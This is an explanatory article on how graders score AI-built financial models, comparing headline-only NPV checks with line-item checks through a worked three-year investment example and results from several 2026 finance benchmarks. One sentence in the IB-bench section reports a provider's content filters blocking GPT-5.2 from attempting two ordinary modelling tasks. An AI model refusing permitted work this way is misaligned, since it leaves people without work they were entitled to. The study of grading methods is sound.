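# Checking line items as well as headline results when grading AI-built financial models

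## Financial models, headline outputs and line items

A financial model is a spreadsheet that calculates financial results from stated inputs through linked formulas. Companies build one before buying a factory, and investors build one before making an offer for a business. The *Financial Modelling Code* (2024) from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, defines the term slightly more narrowly, requiring calculations that run over time and end in a forecast. But according to ICAEW's *Intro to financial modelling part 1*, most practitioners would also count some of the pricing and valuation tools used in banks as financial models. As a rough guide, a model covers many periods and supports a decision, while an ordinary spreadsheet reports figures for one or two periods.

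AI systems can now build such workbooks from a written request, and someone then has to judge the result. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave 101 modelling tasks to about 20 AI agents (language models that carry out long jobs with software tools). On the tasks of medium difficulty and above, the most accurate agent got every required number right 59% of the time. A grader, usually a program, scores the finished workbook. It can check only the final result, or also the rows of figures that lead to it.

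### From inputs to outputs

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. An input cell holds a typed-in number, such as a tax rate. A formula cell computes its value from other cells and updates when they change. If the growth rate is in cell B3 and first-year revenue is in C10, the formula for second-year revenue, in D10, is `=C10*(1+$B$3)`. The dollar signs keep the reference to B3 fixed, so copying the formula one cell to the right computes third-year revenue from D10 and the same growth rate.

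A line item is one row of the model, such as revenue or tax, with a value for each period. ICAEW recommends that periods run horizontally, so that each column represents the same year, month or day in every row. *The FAST Standard* (FAST Standard Organisation, 2019), a set of design rules for spreadsheet models, compares a workbook to the subject of a book, a worksheet to a chapter and a line item to a sentence. On this view, a line item needs a clear label, a unit and a formula short enough to understand at once.

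The last row is the headline output, the final result the user asked for. A user who wants to know whether an investment pays will typically ask for its net present value or its internal rate of return, both defined below. The model needs the other rows because neither figure can be computed directly from a growth rate and a tax rate. Revenue has to be calculated first, followed by costs, profit and tax, and each row uses values from the rows before it.

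Because of that dependence, a small slip can do a lot of damage. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, describe professional models as thousands of interconnected cells, in which one wrong reference can cascade through the rest. Their human experts took more than 18 hours on average to build one. Poeltl and colleagues set a task in which a company model runs daily for ten years (3,653 days). If the modeller forgets to deduct a $100 expense from cash on one day, the error carries into every later day.

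Agents' scores show some sign of this. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) covers seven kinds of financial work, and nearly all agents did worst on company valuations and buyout models, which Vals AI describes as one long chain of linked calculations. They did best on summaries of a company's records, where a mistake tends not to affect other figures. The top-ranked agent scored 70 on valuations and 87 on summaries. Vals AI attributes the gap to the chain, which is plausible, though valuations may also be harder for other reasons.

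### A small investment model

In an example small enough to check by hand, a company can pay 600 (in thousands of dollars, say) today for equipment that will last three years. The equipment brings in revenue of 1,000 in the first year, growing by 10% a year after that. Running costs are 60% of revenue, and the tax rate is 25%. The company discounts future cash flows at 10% a year.

Revenue less running costs gives EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), which is roughly the cash the business earns before tax. Depreciation spreads the price of the equipment over its life, so 600 over three years becomes 200 a year. The company paid the whole 600 at the start, so no cash leaves when it books depreciation, but depreciation lowers its taxable profit. EBITDA less depreciation is EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), and tax is 25% of EBIT. Free cash flow,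 the money left over from the investment each year, is EBITDA less tax.

| Row | Calculation | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | input | 10% | | | |
| Outlay | input | 600 | | | |
| Revenue | previous year × (1 + growth rate) | | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,210 |
| Costs | 60% of revenue | | 600 | 660 | 726 |
| EBITDA | revenue − costs | | 400 | 440 | 484 |
| Depreciation | outlay ÷ 3 | | 200 | 200 | 200 |
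| EBIT | EBITDA − depreciation | | 200 | 240 | 284 |
| Tax | 25% of EBIT | | 50 | 60 | 71 |
| Free cash flow | EBITDA − tax | | 350 | 380 | 413 |
| NPV | discounted free cash flows − outlay | 342.52 | | | |
| IRR | discount rate at which NPV is zero | 39.3% | | | |

Costs, depreciation and tax appear as positive numbers, with labels showing that they should be subtracted. The FAST Standard Organisation recommends this convention for calculation sheets but prefers a minus sign for outflows on presentation sheets.

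In the table, the growth rate affects second-year and third-year revenue, and through revenue it affects costs, EBITDA, EBIT, tax and free cash flow in both years. NPV and IRR depend on these twelve line-item values. The growth rate has no effect on the first year or on depreciation. First-year tax affects only first-year free cash flow, NPV and IRR.

### Net present value and internal rate of return

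Money received today is worth more than the same sum received next year, because its owner can invest it in the meantime. At a rate of 10% a year, 100 today becomes 110 in a year, so 110 in a year is worth 100 today. Discounting reverses this calculation by dividing a future sum by 1.10 once for each year until it arrives.

Net present value, or NPV, is the sum of all the future cash flows, each discounted to today, less the initial outlay. With an outlay I, cash flows CF₁ to CFₙ at the end of years 1 to n, and a discount rate r:

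NPV = −I + CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CFₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

For the small investment this gives:

NPV = −600 + 350/1.10 + 380/1.10² + 413/1.10³ = −600 + 318.18 + 314.05 + 310.29 = 342.52

A positive NPV means that the investment earns more than the discount rate, which Microsoft's *Go with the cash flow*, an introduction to both measures for Excel users, also calls the hurdle rate. Raising that rate from 10% to 11% lowers the NPV by about 5%, to 325.71. In the large company valuations that Krumdick and colleagues have in mind, a one-point error in the rate can change the answer by hundreds of millions of dollars.

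Excel's built-in function for this calculation is a well-documented source of error. Microsoft's *NPV function* help page explains that the function treats the first cash flow in its list as occurring one period from now. The modeller therefore has to leave an outlay made today out of the function and subtract it afterwards. Someone who puts the 600 into the list with the other three figures gets 311.39, because Excel discounts everything by one year too many. All the line items above are still correct in that workbook, and the cell shows a reasonable-looking number with no sign of a mistake.

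The internal rate of return, or IRR, is the discount rate at which NPV is zero. It solves the equation

0 = −I + CF₁/(1 + IRR) + CF₂/(1 + IRR)² + … + CFₙ/(1 + IRR)ⁿ

and for the small investment it comes to 39.3%, well above the 10% that the company requires. Some investments have several such rates, or none. When all the negative cash flows come before the positive ones, as they do here, Microsoft notes that there is only one.

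Most cash flows have no simple formula for the IRR, so Excel searches for it. According to Microsoft's *IRR function* page, the search starts from a guess, 10% unless the user supplies another, and continues until the result is accurate to within 0.00001 percent. If 20 attempts do not find a rate, the cell shows an error. Any rate it finds is therefore a very close approximation. Rounding for display adds a larger difference. The rate in the example is closer to 39.28%, and at exactly 39.3% the NPV is −0.12 rather than zero.

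### What a grader compares

Grading a workbook by its numbers requires a reference workbook, an expert's completed model whose values the grader treats as correct. Poeltl and colleagues, who call this the golden solution, had finance experts write one for each task. Vals AI also uses expert models, both when the agent fills in a given workbook and when it designs its own from scratch.

"Treats as correct" is a weaker claim than "correct". In the small investment, the task states every input and the timing of every payment, so the values follow by arithmetic and two competent analysts will agree on them. To value a real company, an analyst has to choose the growth rate and the discount rate, and another analyst could defensibly choose others. *FrontierFinance*, for instance, leaves agents to form some of the assumptions themselves. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) criticizes benchmarks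 that score valuations against one author's figures, but it accepts a single reference for operations that have one verifiable answer. The calculations in the small investment are of this kind.

A check compares one value in the candidate's workbook with the matching value in the reference workbook, and either passes or fails. If the value is an intermediate one, such as second-year tax, this is a line-item check. Correct work can differ in the last digits, so the comparison needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match. For example, a modeller who rounds the three discount factors to 0.909, 0.826 and 0.751 gets an NPV of 342.19 instead of 342.52. With a tolerance of 0.5, that result passes, but the 311.39 from the misplaced outlay fails.

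The same tolerance of 0.5 would be far too loose for the growth rate. Excel stores 10% as 0.10, so the check would accept any rate from −40% to 60%. The grader needs either a separate tolerance for each kind of cell or a tolerance set as a percentage of the reference value.

The score can be used to evaluate an AI system or to train it. In a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, the score only measures how well a system did. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts many tasks and receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the system to make high-reward attempts more likely.

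In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of check to train a small language model and to test it. They trained it on 5,928 spreadsheet tasks, with a reward that depended on whether all the cells in a specified region matched a reference workbook, allowing a small tolerance for numbers. A run that produced no valid workbook received zero reward. On SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of 912 spreadsheet tasks scored by the same kind of match, the model's success rate rose from 19.3% to 23.4% over the training run. The training tasks came from questions on an Excel forum and were mostly changes to existing workbooks, which are much simpler than building a valuation. The same approach can still be applied to valuations, but the choice of check matters more when it is also used in training, because a bad check then affects what the system learns as well as making its benchmark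 score misleading.

A grader could check 23 cells in the small investment's model. These are the growth input, seven line items (revenue, costs, EBITDA, depreciation, EBIT, tax and free cash flow) in each of the three years, and NPV, the headline output. IRR comes from the same cash flows and is not counted. Poeltl and colleagues chose to test intermediate calculations along with the main results, and their ten-year daily model alone has 130 questions. The designer of a grader for the small investment has to decide whether to score all 23 cells or only NPV, which is all the user asked for.

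## What headline-only scoring and line-item scoring each reward

Headline-only scoring gives a workbook full credit if its NPV matches the one in the reference workbook, and no credit otherwise. Line-item scoring, in its simplest form, gives credit equal to the fraction of the 23 cells that match. If both rules accept values within 2% of the reference value, any NPV from 335.67 to 349.37 counts as a match, and so does any second-year revenue from 1,078 to 1,122.

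An exact copy of the reference gets full marks under either rule, and an empty workbook gets nothing. The two rules give different scores to workbooks that contain mistakes and to correct workbooks that an analyst has set up differently from the reference.

### Four workbooks under both rules

Workbook A has one mistake, a growth rate entered as 5% instead of 10%, and all its formulas are right. Workbook B has two mistakes. It taxes profit at 19% instead of 25%, and it puts the outlay inside Excel's NPV function. Workbooks C and D have no mistakes. C arranges the tax calculation in different rows, and D works in inflation-adjusted money throughout.

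| Workbook | Difference from the reference | NPV | Headline-only score | Matching cells | Line-item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | growth rate of 5% | 305.90 | 0% | 9 of 23 | 39% |
| B | tax rate of 19%, and outlay inside the NPV function | 343.76 | 100% | 17 of 23 | 74% |
| C | correct, with another tax layout | 342.52 | 100% | 17 of 23 | 74% |
| D | correct, in inflation-adjusted terms | 342.52 | 100% | 1 of 23 | 4% |

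A single typed number makes fourteen cells in A wrong: the growth rate, the twelve line-item values that depend on it, and NPV. A loses 61% of the available points as a result. Second-year revenue is 4.5% too low and third-year revenue is 8.9% too low.

B fails only six cells, tax and free cash flow in each of the three years. Its tax is too low (38 instead of 50 in the first year), which makes free cash flow too high. With the outlay in the right place, those cash flows would give an NPV of 378.14, about 10% above the reference. Misplacing the outlay divides that figure by 1.10, giving 343.76, which is within 0.4% of the reference. Either mistake alone would have failed the headline check (the misplaced outlay without the tax error gives 311.39), but B passes because the two errors nearly cancel.

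A tighter tolerance would help only partly. The tolerance of 0.5 from the earlier rounding example rejects an NPV of 343.76, but if the tax rate in B were 19.2% instead of 19%, the NPV would be 342.68, which passes even the tighter check. The figures in B were chosen to illustrate the problem, and two errors rarely cancel this closely. When they do, a grader that checks only the NPV can't detect them.

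Line-item scoring gives the same 74% to a model with two errors and a model with none. It also scores A, which is wrong, far above D, which is right. Headline-only scoring grades A, C and D correctly but gives B full marks, because B's NPV cell is indistinguishable from a correct model's.

### Adding a second headline output

A grader can catch B without checking any line items if the task also asks for the IRR. B's IRR is 42.1%, against 39.3% in the reference. That is about 7% too high in relative terms, so it fails.

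The IRR reveals the tax error because the IRR is unaffected by the misplaced outlay. Misplacing the outlay only divides the NPV by one plus the discount rate, so a rate that made the NPV zero still does. The tax error therefore affects the IRR with no second error to offset it.

For the same reason, the IRR cannot replace the NPV. A workbook whose only fault is the misplaced outlay has exactly the right IRR, so only the NPV check rejects it. When both headlines are checked, wrong cash flows can still pass, but only if the errors in the three years cancel at discount rates of both 10% and 39.3%, which is much less likely than the coincidence in B.

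An IRR calculated from inflation-adjusted cash flows is lower than 39.3%, so D would fail the extra check although its arithmetic is sound. Task writers can avoid this by asking for the IRR before adjusting for inflation. D's NPV needs no such instruction, because money paid today has the same value with or without the adjustment.

### What speaks for each rule

A company that asks for this model will use the NPV to decide whether to spend the 600, and it has no direct use for second-year EBIT. If the NPV is right, the workbook is good enough for that decision, and a score that deducts points for other rows measures something the user did not ask for. The headline also depends less on layout. C and D reach the reference NPV by other routes, and the grader can pass both without being set up to recognize those routes, since it has to find only one cell.

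Some decisions do not need an accurate headline. All four workbooks show a positive NPV, so a company with money to spare would buy the equipment even if it relied on A. But A would mislead a company that could afford only one investment and had another option with an NPV of 320.

One argument for scoring line items is that headline-only scoring gives A the same zero as an empty workbook, even though A has a full set of working formulas and needs one correction. Danial A. defends partial credit for the same reason in *Introducing IB-bench*, arguing that a language model scoring 70% is more useful than one scoring nothing. IB-bench is a set of 33 investment-banking tasks, many of them in Excel. Each attempt gets a mark out of 100 for numerical accuracy, sound formulas and completeness. A mark of 90 or more earns full credit, 50 to 89 earns half, and anything lower earns none.

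In the first round of tests, neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5.2 earned full credit on any of the three hardest tasks. Claude's best mark was 66, for a financial model of a company buyout, which gave it a score of 16.7% on those tasks. GPT-5.2's best was 20, and its provider's content filters blocked it from attempting the other two tasks. Both would have scored zero if only full marks had counted. Three tasks and two older models provide limited evidence about the models themselves, but they show how all-or-nothing scoring can hide differences between models when the work is hard.

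Whether partly correct work is useful depends on who receives it. A developer comparing two versions of an agent learns something when the score on a buyout model rises from 20 to 66, even if neither workbook is fit to use. A client with a workbook that scored 74% does not know which quarter of it is wrong and may have to check everything. The scoring bands in IB-bench partly allow for this, as Danial A. describes work below 50 as unusable.

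Line items also matter if anyone will keep using the model. Suppose someone at the company later notices the 19% tax rate in workbook B and correctly changes it to 25%. The NPV falls from 343.76, which was almost exactly right, to 311.39, which is 9% too low, and whoever made the change will probably suspect the new tax rate. A line-item check would have flagged the tax row before the company received the workbook. It would not have revealed the misplaced outlay, because that mistake affects no line item and B's NPV passes.

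### Both scores on the same attempts: BigFinanceBench

Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *BIGFINANCEBENCH*, take the stronger position that a financial answer is fit for decisions only if another analyst can check how its author arrived at it. They scored the same attempts by final answer and by intermediate steps, so their results show how far the two scores differ in practice. The attempts were records of an agent's searches, calculations and final answer, and no agent had to build a workbook.

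The benchmark has 928 questions, written by 52 finance specialists. Each question comes with a reference answer and a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria, each worth a stated number of points. The rubrics contain 15,656 criteria in total, about 17 per question.

One question about Udemy, an online-learning company, asks how fast its recurring revenue from business customers would grow over a year under given assumptions. The agent has to find the current figure ($527.20 million) and a retention rate (97%), and multiply them to get $511.38 million. Adding $25 million from new customers gives $536.38 million, which is 1.74% more than the starting figure. The rubric gives 10 of its 32 points for the 1.74%. An agent that did everything right until the last division would get 69% under this rubric and zero if only the final answer were scored.

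A rubric like this could easily penalize correct work that used a different method, as cell matching penalizes C and D. To limit this, Wang and colleagues told the question writers to include a step only if 95 of 100 finance experts would expect it in any perfect answer, whatever the method. This was a rule of thumb, and nobody tested whether the criteria met it.

Ten agents attempted every question three times, with access to web search, company filings and a tool for running Python code. Two language models graded the traces by checking whether each criterion was met. The rubric score is the share of points earned, averaged over the questions.

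| System | Rubric score | Final answers correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 41.5% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 44.3% | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 38.4% | 20.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.9% | 35.7% | 19.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.3% | 30.0% | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2% | 26.6% | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% | 5.8 |
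| Gemma 4 31B | 34.7% | 20.8% | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.3% | 6.6% | 15.7 |

Every system scored higher on the rubric than on final answers, by 15.95 points on average. Rogo, the company behind the benchmark, takes this to mean that scoring only final answers gives too little credit for the work. It says agents often find the right filings and follow the right logic, then get no credit because of a small arithmetic or copying error at the end.

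That must happen sometimes, but the paper's breakdown suggests that much of the trouble starts earlier. Wang and colleagues looked separately at attempts in which the system had found all the required data and chosen all the right definitions. In those attempts, nine of the ten systems earned between 84% and 88% of the calculation points. The systems differed much more in how often they met both conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 444 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 181. So a good part of the extra credit probably goes to attempts that had gone wrong well before the last step.

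The choice of questions may also have widened the gap. A question qualified only if Rogo's own agent and at least one other leading system had answered it wrongly. This selection lowers final-answer accuracy, probably by more than it lowers the rubric score, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary work. The size of the gap is also weak evidence about which rule is better, since almost any scheme with partial credit will give higher marks than one without.

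Rubric scores and final-answer scores rank the ten systems in nearly the same order, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.94. In 41 of the 45 possible pairs, the same system scored higher on both measures. Three of the four exceptions involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, which overtakes Qwen 3.6 27B, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash when only final answers count. The fourth is between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, whose rubric scores are the same to one decimal place.

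Final answers alone would therefore have ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the rubrics. The rankings agree partly because the final answer is itself a rubric criterion and always carries a substantial share of the points. The rubric also separated the top three agents less, with a spread of 0.3 points compared with 5.9 points on final answers.

Average scores can also agree even when the scores for single attempts often differ. If workbooks like B and D turn up about equally often for every agent, they barely affect the ranking, but the grader still gives each of them the wrong score. The correlation is therefore much more reassuring for a benchmark designer than for a company that has to accept or reject one particular financial model, or for someone training an agent by rewarding attempts one at a time.

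The two Gemini models show the clearest reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 8.7 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash on final answers but 2.3 points behind on the rubric. Rogo attributes this to Pro often giving a confident answer without completing the process, while Flash works more methodically.

The step limit could account for part of the reversal. Each attempt was limited to 50 steps, and Flash reached that limit without submitting an answer in 34% of its attempts. Kimi K2.6, which Pro also overtakes on final answers, did so in 33%. An attempt that runs out of steps can still earn points for the data it has found, but not for a final answer. With a higher limit, the reversal might shrink or disappear.

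Pro's side of the reversal is harder to interpret because the judges could give credit only for steps they could see in the trace. An agent that reached the right answer with little visible working therefore lost rubric points. The lack of visible working is a defect for a reviewer who has to check the result, but someone who only needs the number may not mind. A correct spreadsheet model can lose points in the same way when it combines several rows of the reference in one formula.

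The rubric scores also depended more on which model was judging. On final answers, the two judge models' averages differed by less than 1.3 points for every system. On the rubric, GPT-5.5 scored 5.3 points higher with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge than with Gemini 3.1 Pro, enough to move it from third place to first. Wang and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores to reduce this effect. A program that compares numbers in cells avoids it, provided the program has found the right cells.

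### Partial credit against a perfect answer

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) compares partial credit with a stricter scoring method. Its 927 questions cover the work of junior financial analysts, mostly research in company filings. The published scores come from 450 of these questions, which Vals AI keeps private. Each question has several weighted checks, and Vals AI marks some as dealbreakers because an answer without those facts or numbers is unsatisfactory.

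The partial-credit score is the weighted average of the checks, but an answer that fails any dealbreaker gets zero. The all-pass score gives full marks if every check passes and zero otherwise. In the June 2026 results, the leading system, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a partial-credit score of 57.86%, and no system reached 46% on all-pass. The two scores differed by 11 to 13 points across the leaderboard.

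The gap of 11 to 13 points here measures something different from the 16-point gap in BigFinanceBench. An all-pass score is stricter than headline-only scoring, because a correct final answer does not make up for a missing intermediate figure. Partial credit is stricter here too, because one failed dealbreaker reduces the score to zero. An answer with a crucial number wrong therefore gets zero on both measures and adds nothing to the gap. The whole gap comes from answers that got the essentials right, as Vals AI defined them, but missed something else.

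How well this works depends on which checks are dealbreakers. One published example asks whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay a rebate to policyholders in 2020 or 2025, and if not, in which year it came closer. The expected answer is that it owed none in either year. The agent replied that Centene had paid rebates under state-level plans in both years, but would have owed none as a single company. It failed both checks on whether a rebate was due and still scored 60. Making those checks dealbreakers would have reduced the score to zero, which seems harsh for a reply that explicitly distinguished state-level rebates from what Centene would owe as a single company and gave figures for the rebates.

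Individual checks can be all-or-nothing as well. Vals AI describes an attempt by GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, at a discounted cash flow valuation, which estimates a company's worth from its future cash flows. After 34 rounds of work, its figures were close to the expected ones but outside the tolerance, so it scored zero on most of the checks. Financial modelling was one of the two hardest of the benchmark's nine categories, and no system scored above 23% on it. Partial credit shows progress only when some intermediate values are within the tolerance. If an early figure is slightly off and every later figure carries the error, a long list of checks can give almost as little credit as a single check.

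An all-pass rule on the 23 cells of the small investment model would reject all four workbooks. Rejecting A and B would be correct, but C and D would fail because neither has the same values in the same rows as the reference.

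## How correct models of the same investment can differ

Workbooks C and D are valid alternatives, meaning correct models whose line items, layout or method differ from those of the reference workbook. For each difference, a grader needs to know which numbers stay the same.

| Difference | Example | Line items | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | costs shown as −600 instead of 600 | same amounts | same |
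| Merged or split lines | EBITDA calculated as 40% of revenue, with no cost row | some missing or extra, the rest the same | same |
| Algebra | workbook C, which has no EBIT or tax row | some replaced by other amounts | same |
| Method | workbook D, in inflation-adjusted money | most or all different | same |
| Convention | cash arriving in the middle of each year | sometimes different | usually different |

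A model that follows another convention is a valid alternative only if the task left that convention open.

### Signs, units and rows

The reference workbook shows first-year costs as 600, but another modeller may enter them as −600, put the rows in a different order, or use dollars instead of thousands of dollars. The change of units turns the NPV of 342.52 into 342,524. None of these choices changes the investment, but a program that compares cell contents literally could reject a workbook for any of them.

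Poeltl and colleagues tolerate some of these differences. They accept either sign for costs and other outflows, but they require the correct sign for net figures and balances, which makes sense because a free cash flow of −350 means the opposite of 350. They ignore differences in display, such as 0.25 for 25% or parentheses around a negative number, but never accept a different unit scale, such as thousands where the answer should be in millions. The unit rule is strict on a workbook that labels its units clearly, though a grader given only the number can't distinguish a change of unit from an error by a factor of a thousand.

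Merging lines removes cells from the comparison. A workbook that calculates EBITDA as 40% of revenue needs no cost row, so it lacks three of the 23 cells and matches the other 20. A model can also add cells by splitting lines. ICAEW's *Intro to financial modelling part 17* describes the corkscrew account, a standard layout for a balance that changes over time, with rows for the opening balance, the movements and the closing balance. For the equipment, this account would start the first year at 600, subtract 200 of depreciation and end at 400, which becomes the second year's opening balance. It would still include the 200 from the reference, but probably as −200 and under another label.

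A modeller could even put the whole calculation into one cell. The NPV would be right, but the formula would be hard to review. Poeltl and colleagues found that agents tended to write long, nested formulas with this problem on harder tasks. A grader may reasonably deduct marks for that, but the fault is in the workbook's readability, not its values.

### Workbook C: the same cash flow by other algebra

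Workbook C multiplies out the brackets in the reference calculation of free cash flow:

EBITDA − 25% × (EBITDA − depreciation) = 75% × EBITDA + 25% × depreciation

Free cash flow is 300 + 50 = 350 in the first year, 330 + 50 = 380 in the second and 363 + 50 = 413 in the third. All three figures match the reference.

A workbook without a cost row still calculates the costs inside another formula, but C never calculates EBIT. It instead calculates two amounts that the reference lacks, EBITDA less 25% and the 50 a year that depreciation saves in tax. A reviewer can recover the tax figures of 50, 60 and 71 by subtracting free cash flow from EBITDA.

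The two layouts agree for any revenue and costs, as long as tax is always 25% of EBIT. A loss can break that condition. Fernández (2005), in *Equivalence of Ten Different Methods for Valuing Companies by Cash Flow Discounting*, gives the example of an invented company with a 40% statutory tax rate. It loses 10 in its first year and pays no tax. In the second year it deducts that loss from a profit of 110 and pays 40 in tax, an effective rate of 36.4%.

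Suppose the equipment brought in only 400 in its first year, with costs of 240. EBITDA would be 160 and EBIT −40. If the company gets no refund for a loss, its free cash flow that year is 160, but C's formula gives 170. The reference makes the same error because it also applies a flat 25% tax rate. A better reference would set tax to zero in a loss year, and C would then match it on the original inputs but not on the new ones.

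### Workbook D: inflation-adjusted money

The reference uses nominal figures, which are the amounts of money that will change hands. Workbook D uses real figures, which are the same amounts expressed in today's purchasing power. With inflation of 3% a year, D divides the first year's free cash flow by 1.03, the second by 1.03² and the third by 1.03³, which gives 339.81, 358.19 and 377.95.

The discount rate has to change as well. A return of 10% in money is worth less in purchasing power when prices rise by 3%, and the exact real rate is 1.10/1.03 − 1, or 6.80%. For the second year, the calculation is:

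(380/1.03²) ÷ (1.10/1.03)² = 380/1.10² = 314.05

The inflation factors cancel every year, so the NPV is still 342.52. Hardly anything else in the workbook matches. Even the growth input becomes 6.80%, because D forecasts revenue growth in purchasing power.

This works only if the modeller adjusts everything. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) told federal agencies never to combine nominal and real values in one analysis. Discounting the nominal cash flows at the real rate of 6.80% gives an NPV of 399.97, which is 17% too high. Depreciation is easier to get wrong. The tax rules in the example fix it at 200 a year in nominal terms, so its real value falls to 194.17, 188.52 and 183.03. A modeller who converts everything else but leaves depreciation at 200 overstates the tax saving and gets an NPV of 349.89, just outside a 2% tolerance.

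OMB also allows an approximate real rate, the nominal rate minus inflation. Here that is 7%, which gives D an NPV of 338.95. This is about 1% below the reference, so it passes with a tolerance of 2% and fails with a tolerance of 0.5.

D's IRR of 35.2% is a real rate, equal to the nominal 39.3% adjusted for 3% inflation (1.393/1.03 − 1). Both figures are correct if the task doesn't specify whether the IRR should be real or nominal.

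### Valuing an investment with borrowed money

Line items differ more when the company borrows. Suppose it borrows 300 of the 600 at 6% a year and repays 100 at the end of each year. Interest is 18, 12 and 6. Interest reduces taxable profit, so the loan saves the company 4.50, 3.00 and 1.50 in tax. Analysts commonly account for the loan and its tax saving in one of three ways.

The first is to discount free cash flow at the weighted average cost of capital, or WACC. This rate averages the return that shareholders require and the after-tax interest rate on the debt, weighted by the shares of the investment's value that belong to shareholders and lenders. The cash flows stay at 350, 380 and 413, and the tax saving appears only as a lower discount rate.

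With adjusted present value (APV), the analyst values the investment as if it had no debt and then adds the value of the tax savings. Discounting the same cash flows at 10% gives 342.52. The tax savings, discounted at the loan's rate of 6%, add about 8.2.

In the flows-to-equity method, the analyst counts only the money that reaches shareholders after interest, tax and loan repayments. Shareholders put in 300 instead of 600, and they require a return of more than 10% because the lender has first claim on the cash.

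| | WACC | APV | Flows to equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax in year 1 | 50.00 | 50.00, less a separate saving of 4.50 | 45.50 |
| Cash flows | 350, 380, 413 | 350, 380, 413, plus savings of 4.50, 3.00, 1.50 | 236.50, 271.00, 308.50 |
| Discount rates by year | 9.49%, 9.54%, 9.59% | 10% for the cash flows, 6% for the savings | 11.79%, 11.60%, 11.42% |
| Outlay | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| NPV | 350.70 | 350.70 | 350.70 |
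| Line items it lacks | tax saving on interest, cash flow to shareholders | average cost of capital, cash flow to shareholders | free cash flow before financing, average cost of capital |

The row labelled "tax" is the most likely to mislead a grader. It correctly shows 45.50 in a workbook built on flows to equity and 50 in one built on WACC.

Fernández's *Equivalence of the APV, WACC and flows to equity approaches* shows that these three methods always give the same value "if used correctly". His 2005 paper extends the result to ten methods. For his invented company, all ten put the value of the shares at 543.98. An analyst can reach that value starting from free cash flow, which is 135 in the first year, from cash flow to shareholders, which is zero, or from economic value added (operating profit after tax, less a charge for the capital the company uses), which is −75.

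To be used correctly, the methods need the same forecast and borrowing plan, discount rates that change from year to year as debt becomes a larger or smaller share of the value, and WACC weights that come from the valuation itself. According to Fernández, the most common error is to take the weights from the company's books. In the small investment, the books show 300 of debt out of 600, or half, but the investment is worth 950.70 before subtracting the outlay, so debt is less than a third of its value. Using the book weights and the first-year return on equity gives a WACC of 8.15% and an NPV of 375.06, which is about 7% too high.

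Using the right weights makes the calculation circular, because the discount rate depends on the value it is used to calculate. A spreadsheet can solve this by starting from a guessed value and recalculating until the guess and the result agree. Poeltl and colleagues give the example of an agent that guesses an equity value of $60 million, calculates a valuation of $80 million from it, and stops without recalculating. APV avoids the circularity when the amounts of debt are known in advance.

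The NPV also depends on how risky the analyst assumes the tax savings are, and Fernández describes several competing theories. Stewart Myers proposed discounting the savings at the required return on the debt, as in the table above. Robert Harris and John Pringle proposed using the return the business would have to earn without debt, which is 10% here and lowers the NPV to 350.22. Fernández's own formula gives 355.35. Two workbooks that use different theories will therefore give different NPVs, even though the three methods agree within any one theory.

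Some authors base the choice on how the company borrows. If the company has fixed the amounts of debt in advance, as in this example, they discount the savings at the rate on the debt. If it keeps debt at a constant share of its value, they use another formula. *A Practitioners Toolkit on Valuation* shows that the three methods agree for both constant debt and a constant ratio of debt to equity, provided the formula for the return on equity matches the borrowing policy.

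The methods agree algebraically because Fernández defines the WACC as the rate that makes them agree, and the rates in the table come from the same requirement. An analyst who estimates the return on equity from market data is unlikely to get exactly 11.79%, so careful models of a real company can still produce noticeably different valuations.

### Conventions that change the answer

In every model so far, a year's cash arrives on the last day of the year. For a business that sells all year round, OMB considers it more appropriate to discount as if the cash arrived mid-year. Each inflow then comes six months earlier, which multiplies its present value by the square root of 1.10, or 1.0488. The present value of the small investment's inflows (without the loan) rises from 942.52 to 988.53. The company still pays the 600 today, so the NPV rises 13%, from 342.52 to 388.53.

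The NPV in OMB's own example rises much less, from $36.01 to $37.25. Both the costs and the benefits are spread over ten years, so the whole NPV rises by 3.4%. Scaling the small investment's whole NPV in the same way, by multiplying 342.52 by 1.0488, gives 359.24. That is wrong under either convention, because it also shifts the timing of an outlay that the company makes today.

Mid-year discounting leaves the other 22 cells unchanged, so line-item checks can't show whether the modeller chose a different convention or made a mistake in the last formula.

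The way a modeller calculates interest can change line items a lot while barely changing the NPV. With the loan of 300, interest is 18, 12 and 6 when calculated on the opening balance, and 15, 9 and 3 when calculated on the average of the opening and closing balances. Using the average lowers the three interest cells by 17%, 25% and 50%, but it lowers the NPV in the APV workbook by only 0.6%, from 350.70 to 348.69.

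Which figure is better depends on when the company repays. Interest on the opening balance is exact if the company repays at the end of the year, and *Parallel Model in Project Finance and Becoming a Top Modeller* points out that anyone using it implicitly assumes this. Interest on the average balance is closer if the company repays in monthly instalments. Corporate Finance Institute's *Forecasting Finance (Equity, Debt, Interest)* calls the average typically the most accurate choice, but warns that it can create a circular reference. This happens when interest affects the cash left for repayment, because the repayment changes the average balance and so the interest. Poeltl and colleagues accept average debt as a valid reason for a circular reference if the modeller documents it.

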